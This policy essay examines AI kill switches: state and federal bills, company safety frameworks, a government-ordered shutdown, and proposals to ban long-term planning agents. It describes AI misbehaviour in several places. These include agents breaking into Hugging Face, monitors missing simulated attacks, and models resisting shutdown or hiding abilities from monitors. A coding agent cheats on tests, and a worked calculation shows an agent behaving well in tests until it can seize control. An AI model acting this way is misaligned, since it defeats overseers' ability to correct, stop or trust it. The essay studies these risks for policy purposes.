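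SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, would have gone further. Before training a model that cost more than $100 million, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly shut down the training and every copy of the model under its control. Companies running large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off customers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, a decision discussed in *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024). His main stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and he didn't argue that developers should be free to build models they couldn't stop.

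SB 1047 would have required a kill switch controlled by the developer, although the attorney Andrellos Mitchell, in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful*, describes the bill as an attempt to require kill switches that the government could use. The requirement didn't cover copies outside the developer's control, so a stolen model could have kept running.

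Congress might override SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that protect people better than the federal rules, but hadn't published new bill text by late November.

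### What the companies have promised

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to follow their own frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But each developer writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. What this rule requires of a developer therefore depends heavily on what its framework promises.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework deals with shutdown resistance most directly. The September 2025 version covers models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. One warning sign is that a model can reason about its situation and evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control. Google DeepMind suggests automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning as a first response, which works only as long as that reasoning shows what the model is doing. The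 company also commits to reviewing a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough, before releasing a model that reaches certain ability levels.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 listed "undermining safeguards" as a research subject but set no threshold that would trigger action. Its firm commitments covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model that reached the "High" level in one of these areas needed safeguards before release, and one that reached "Critical" also needed them during development. Shutdown resistance alone would not have triggered either requirement. OpenAI has since begun to require safety cases as a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

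Axios reports that OpenAI staff must now pause suspicious activity unless they identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes. That is a sensible default, because staff who can't decide have to stop the agent. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Anthropic once promised to pause training if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place, but it weakened this promise in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version commits it to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models, while any promise to delay development depends partly on whether Anthropic thinks it is ahead of its competitors. The argument for the change is that less careful companies may overtake one that stops alone. The change also means that nobody outside Anthropic can identify a result that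 would definitely make it stop.

Those reports can at least be candid. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. According to Axios, the monitors missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. METR then spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Such gaps limit the protection that a framework relying on monitoring can provide.

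Businesses that use agents can also buy a stop function. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that halts a single request, an agent or a whole company account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs. For the warehouse owner, blocking credentials would be better than asking the agent to stop, as long as the agent hadn't created other credentials.

### A shutdown without rules for shutdowns

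On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that the episode exposed an enormous power with no coherent rules about when the government should use it.

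The order worked because Anthropic ran the models and obeyed. It relied on export controls, which govern who may have access to a technology, and it didn't require anyone to turn off a machine. It would have done little about a copy running on someone else's computers.

The US government's agreements with AI companies are voluntary. In July, DW noted that companies' promises to show new models to US authorities before release didn't include a kill switch. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what to check. If the standards include stopping a model within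 a set time, the audits could test whether companies can do it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require some companies to be able to stop their AI models. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It would cover companies that offer a model to others, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and used a model whose training needed more than $100 million of computing.

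These companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down completely. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which includes:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down
- a model hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage
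- a model pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended

After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to slow down or stop the model. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, which wouldn't suspend the order, and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. This would avoid much of the delay that Colgan and colleagues expect when officials have to go to court first.

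But the bill might not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which came to light two days before the bill was introduced. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers models offered to outside users. The break-in began in a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

It might also miss the rented agent in Colgan and colleagues' example. The mid-sized firm that runs the agent earns too little to qualify. The developer of the original model probably qualifies, but it doesn't control the firm's version.

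The penalties would deter companies with low earnings more than those with high earnings. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. A company that earned $500 million a year from its model would take in about $1.4 million a day, so it could hardly afford to disobey. One that earned $50 billion a year would take in about $137 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay the penalty, at least until the government got a court to intervene.

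### Should a kill switch be compulsory?

The best argument for making kill switches mandatory is that companies have good reasons not to use the ones they already have. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Vermeer tells Hall that turning off a system locally is "probably technically trivial" but has competitive and operational costs. A company that shuts down its best model for a week loses customers immediately, while most of the harm from leaving it running may fall on other people. AFP's *Can we shut down AI?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic co-founder also thinks kill switches may need to be mandatory.

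Opponents worry about the switch's side effects. The Washington Examiner article, written by lawyers and technologists, favours a law focused on rigorous testing, secure design and resilience instead, because of the risks to critical infrastructure. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and urges organisations to plan for one.

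The bill partly addresses this concern by asking the Secretary to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving an important service to an earlier version. A hospital that could fall back on last year's model would lose much less in a shutdown. But the earlier version has to be ready before the emergency, and somebody has to pay for that. A kill switch is therefore more useful when such fallbacks exist, because officials will hesitate to stop a model that nobody can do without.

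A switch could also stop the wrong system for the wrong reason. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that it remains unclear who would give the order, what it would turn off and when it would be justified. The bill is fairly clear about who would give the order but defines poorly when it would be justified. On a literal reading, a coding agent that cheated on a customer's tests would be pursuing an unintended goal, which would give the Secretary grounds for an order. The order would have to be proportionate, but a government that disliked a company could still make a lot of trouble for it. A narrower list of incidents, or a rule that orders expire after a few days unless a judge extends them, would reduce that risk without delaying the first stop.

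Some experts also think that "switch" is the wrong word. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School tells Hall that companies need a set of measures to stop, isolate and safely limit a system, and policies agreed in advance. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests something closer to a real switch, in which each chip in a data centre would stop unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. This is in effect an expiring licence that lasts one minute, so a fault that interrupted the messages for even two minutes could stop every data centre that depended on them.

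### A ban on agents that nobody can test

Cohen, whose work on reward includes the box-and-camera example, has also argued for preventing the most dangerous agents from being built. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in Science with Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell among its co-authors, deals with long-term planning agents. These are designed to make plans and to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal better over a long period.

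*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, quotes the conclusion that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" (long-term planning agents). Under the proposal, governments would also strictly control the resources needed to build them. The argument is that, to find out whether a very capable agent would escape human control, testers have to give it an opportunity. If the opportunity is real, the test itself could cause the disaster. If it is fake, the agent may notice and behave well until it gets a real one, so passing the test doesn't show that the agent is safe.

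A fake opportunity to seize control reveals less about an agent that expects a real one later. Suppose seizing control is worth 10 to an agent, ordinary work is worth 1, and getting caught is worth 0. If this is its only chance, it should try whenever it thinks the opportunity is more than 10% likely to be real, so a reasonably convincing test would expose it. But if it expects that passing the test will give it a 60% chance of an opportunity after release that is sure to succeed, and ordinary work otherwise, then waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4. It should then try now only if it is more than 64% sure that the opportunity is real. Tests are therefore least informative about a patient agent that is confident of being released, which is the kind that worries Cohen.

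This is a strong argument against treating a passed test as proof of safety, but a weaker one for a ban, because tests aren't the only source of evidence. Researchers can examine a model's internal states, for instance, and the agent may not be able to control what they find. But those methods would have to become much more reliable before a regulator could depend on them for an agent that might do irreversible harm.

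### Where would the line be?

A ban also needs a definition that developers can't easily get round. Many companies want agents that can work on a project for weeks, and the proposal doesn't specify exactly how long a "long" horizon is. If the limit were a day, a developer could restart the agent every morning with yesterday's notes. The agent might then pursue one goal for a year without planning more than a day ahead in any session.

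"Sufficiently capable" is just as difficult to define. Cohen and colleagues want regulators to treat a system as dangerous if it was trained with enough resources that it might have dangerous abilities. Regulators then wouldn't have to rely on tests, because they can measure computing power without the agent's cooperation. But Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, objects that Cohen and colleagues don't specify how much is enough, and that training resources are becoming a poor guide to ability. Much of an agent's ability to reason now comes from computing it does while working, after training.

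Counting that computing as well wouldn't solve the problem. Osogami points out that several organisations could run the same agent in parallel, that one run can reuse the results of another, and that an agent that keeps learning has no clear end to its training.

Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take by itself. In the simplest version, once experience has shown that sequences of up to 999 actions have very low risk, regulators allow 1,000. At one action every ten seconds, that would take a little under three hours. This kind of limit is easy to understand and doesn't depend on how developers built the agent.

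The weakness is that an agent may behave well for 999 actions because it is waiting for a better opportunity. Osogami acknowledges that agents could act harmlessly until a chosen date. The proposal also depends on developers being able to identify and exclude individually harmful actions, but changing one line in a permissions file can look harmless and still lock out the site manager. Somebody also has to decide what restarts the count, because if clicking "continue" is enough, a tired employee will soon click without reading.

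Enforcing a ban would be even harder. A developer could train an agent in secret or in a country without the ban, and a company with a capable language model might turn it into a long-term planner with relatively little work. Cohen and colleagues therefore want controls on the resources needed to build these agents as well as on the agents themselves. Such controls would affect many harmless projects and become less effective as computing got cheaper.

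In *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, Salib (2025) suggests giving AI systems themselves legal duties or powers, as the law does for companies. An agent with something to lose might have a reason to obey. But if the law let an agent own property and make contracts, the agent could use those powers to build barriers. The warehouse agent could hire its own guards, for example. A right to a hearing before shutdown would also be a barrier, and the courts would have to protect it.

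### Could countries agree on a way to stop?

A national rule doesn't control agents in other countries. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) notes that slowing American companies could give China an advantage. Britain faced a similar argument in September, when its government rejected calls for a kill switch. Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026) reports the objection that superintelligent systems built in the US would leave a country behind anyway.

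On 30 November, the British Prime Minister's Office published a call by Andy Burnham for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The Chinese news outlet ifeng reported on 3 November that China's economic planning agency would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Neither plan yet requires anyone to be able to stop an AI system, but standards recognised by both countries could make it easier to check compliance with a later agreement.

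Many people in the AI industry want stronger measures. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. Their position resembles that of two countries that would each rather stop together than continue together, but won't stop alone.

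Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described an "off-switch" for AI to a Canadian parliamentary committee (testimony on openparliament.ca). The term refers to the technical, institutional and legal means to restrict the development and spread of the most powerful general systems if governments decide to, not to turning off all AI. Bourgon concedes that the political will is missing, and wants countries to build the means first so that they have the option later. This is easier to agree on than an immediate halt because no country has to give up its industry to join, but each must still accept inspections, which may reveal military secrets.

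*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, adds regular drills in which all advanced AI services would shut down for five minutes every six months, with penalties for countries or companies that didn't take part. The drills are modelled on the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which operators test every hour. Ten minutes of downtime a year is a small burden, and the first drill would probably reveal many services that nobody knew depended on AI.

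But it would be hard to tell whether everyone had stopped. Inspectors couldn't rely on a fall in electricity demand, because data centres can keep running on backup power. They would need access to the data centres, or chips that could prove when they are idle.
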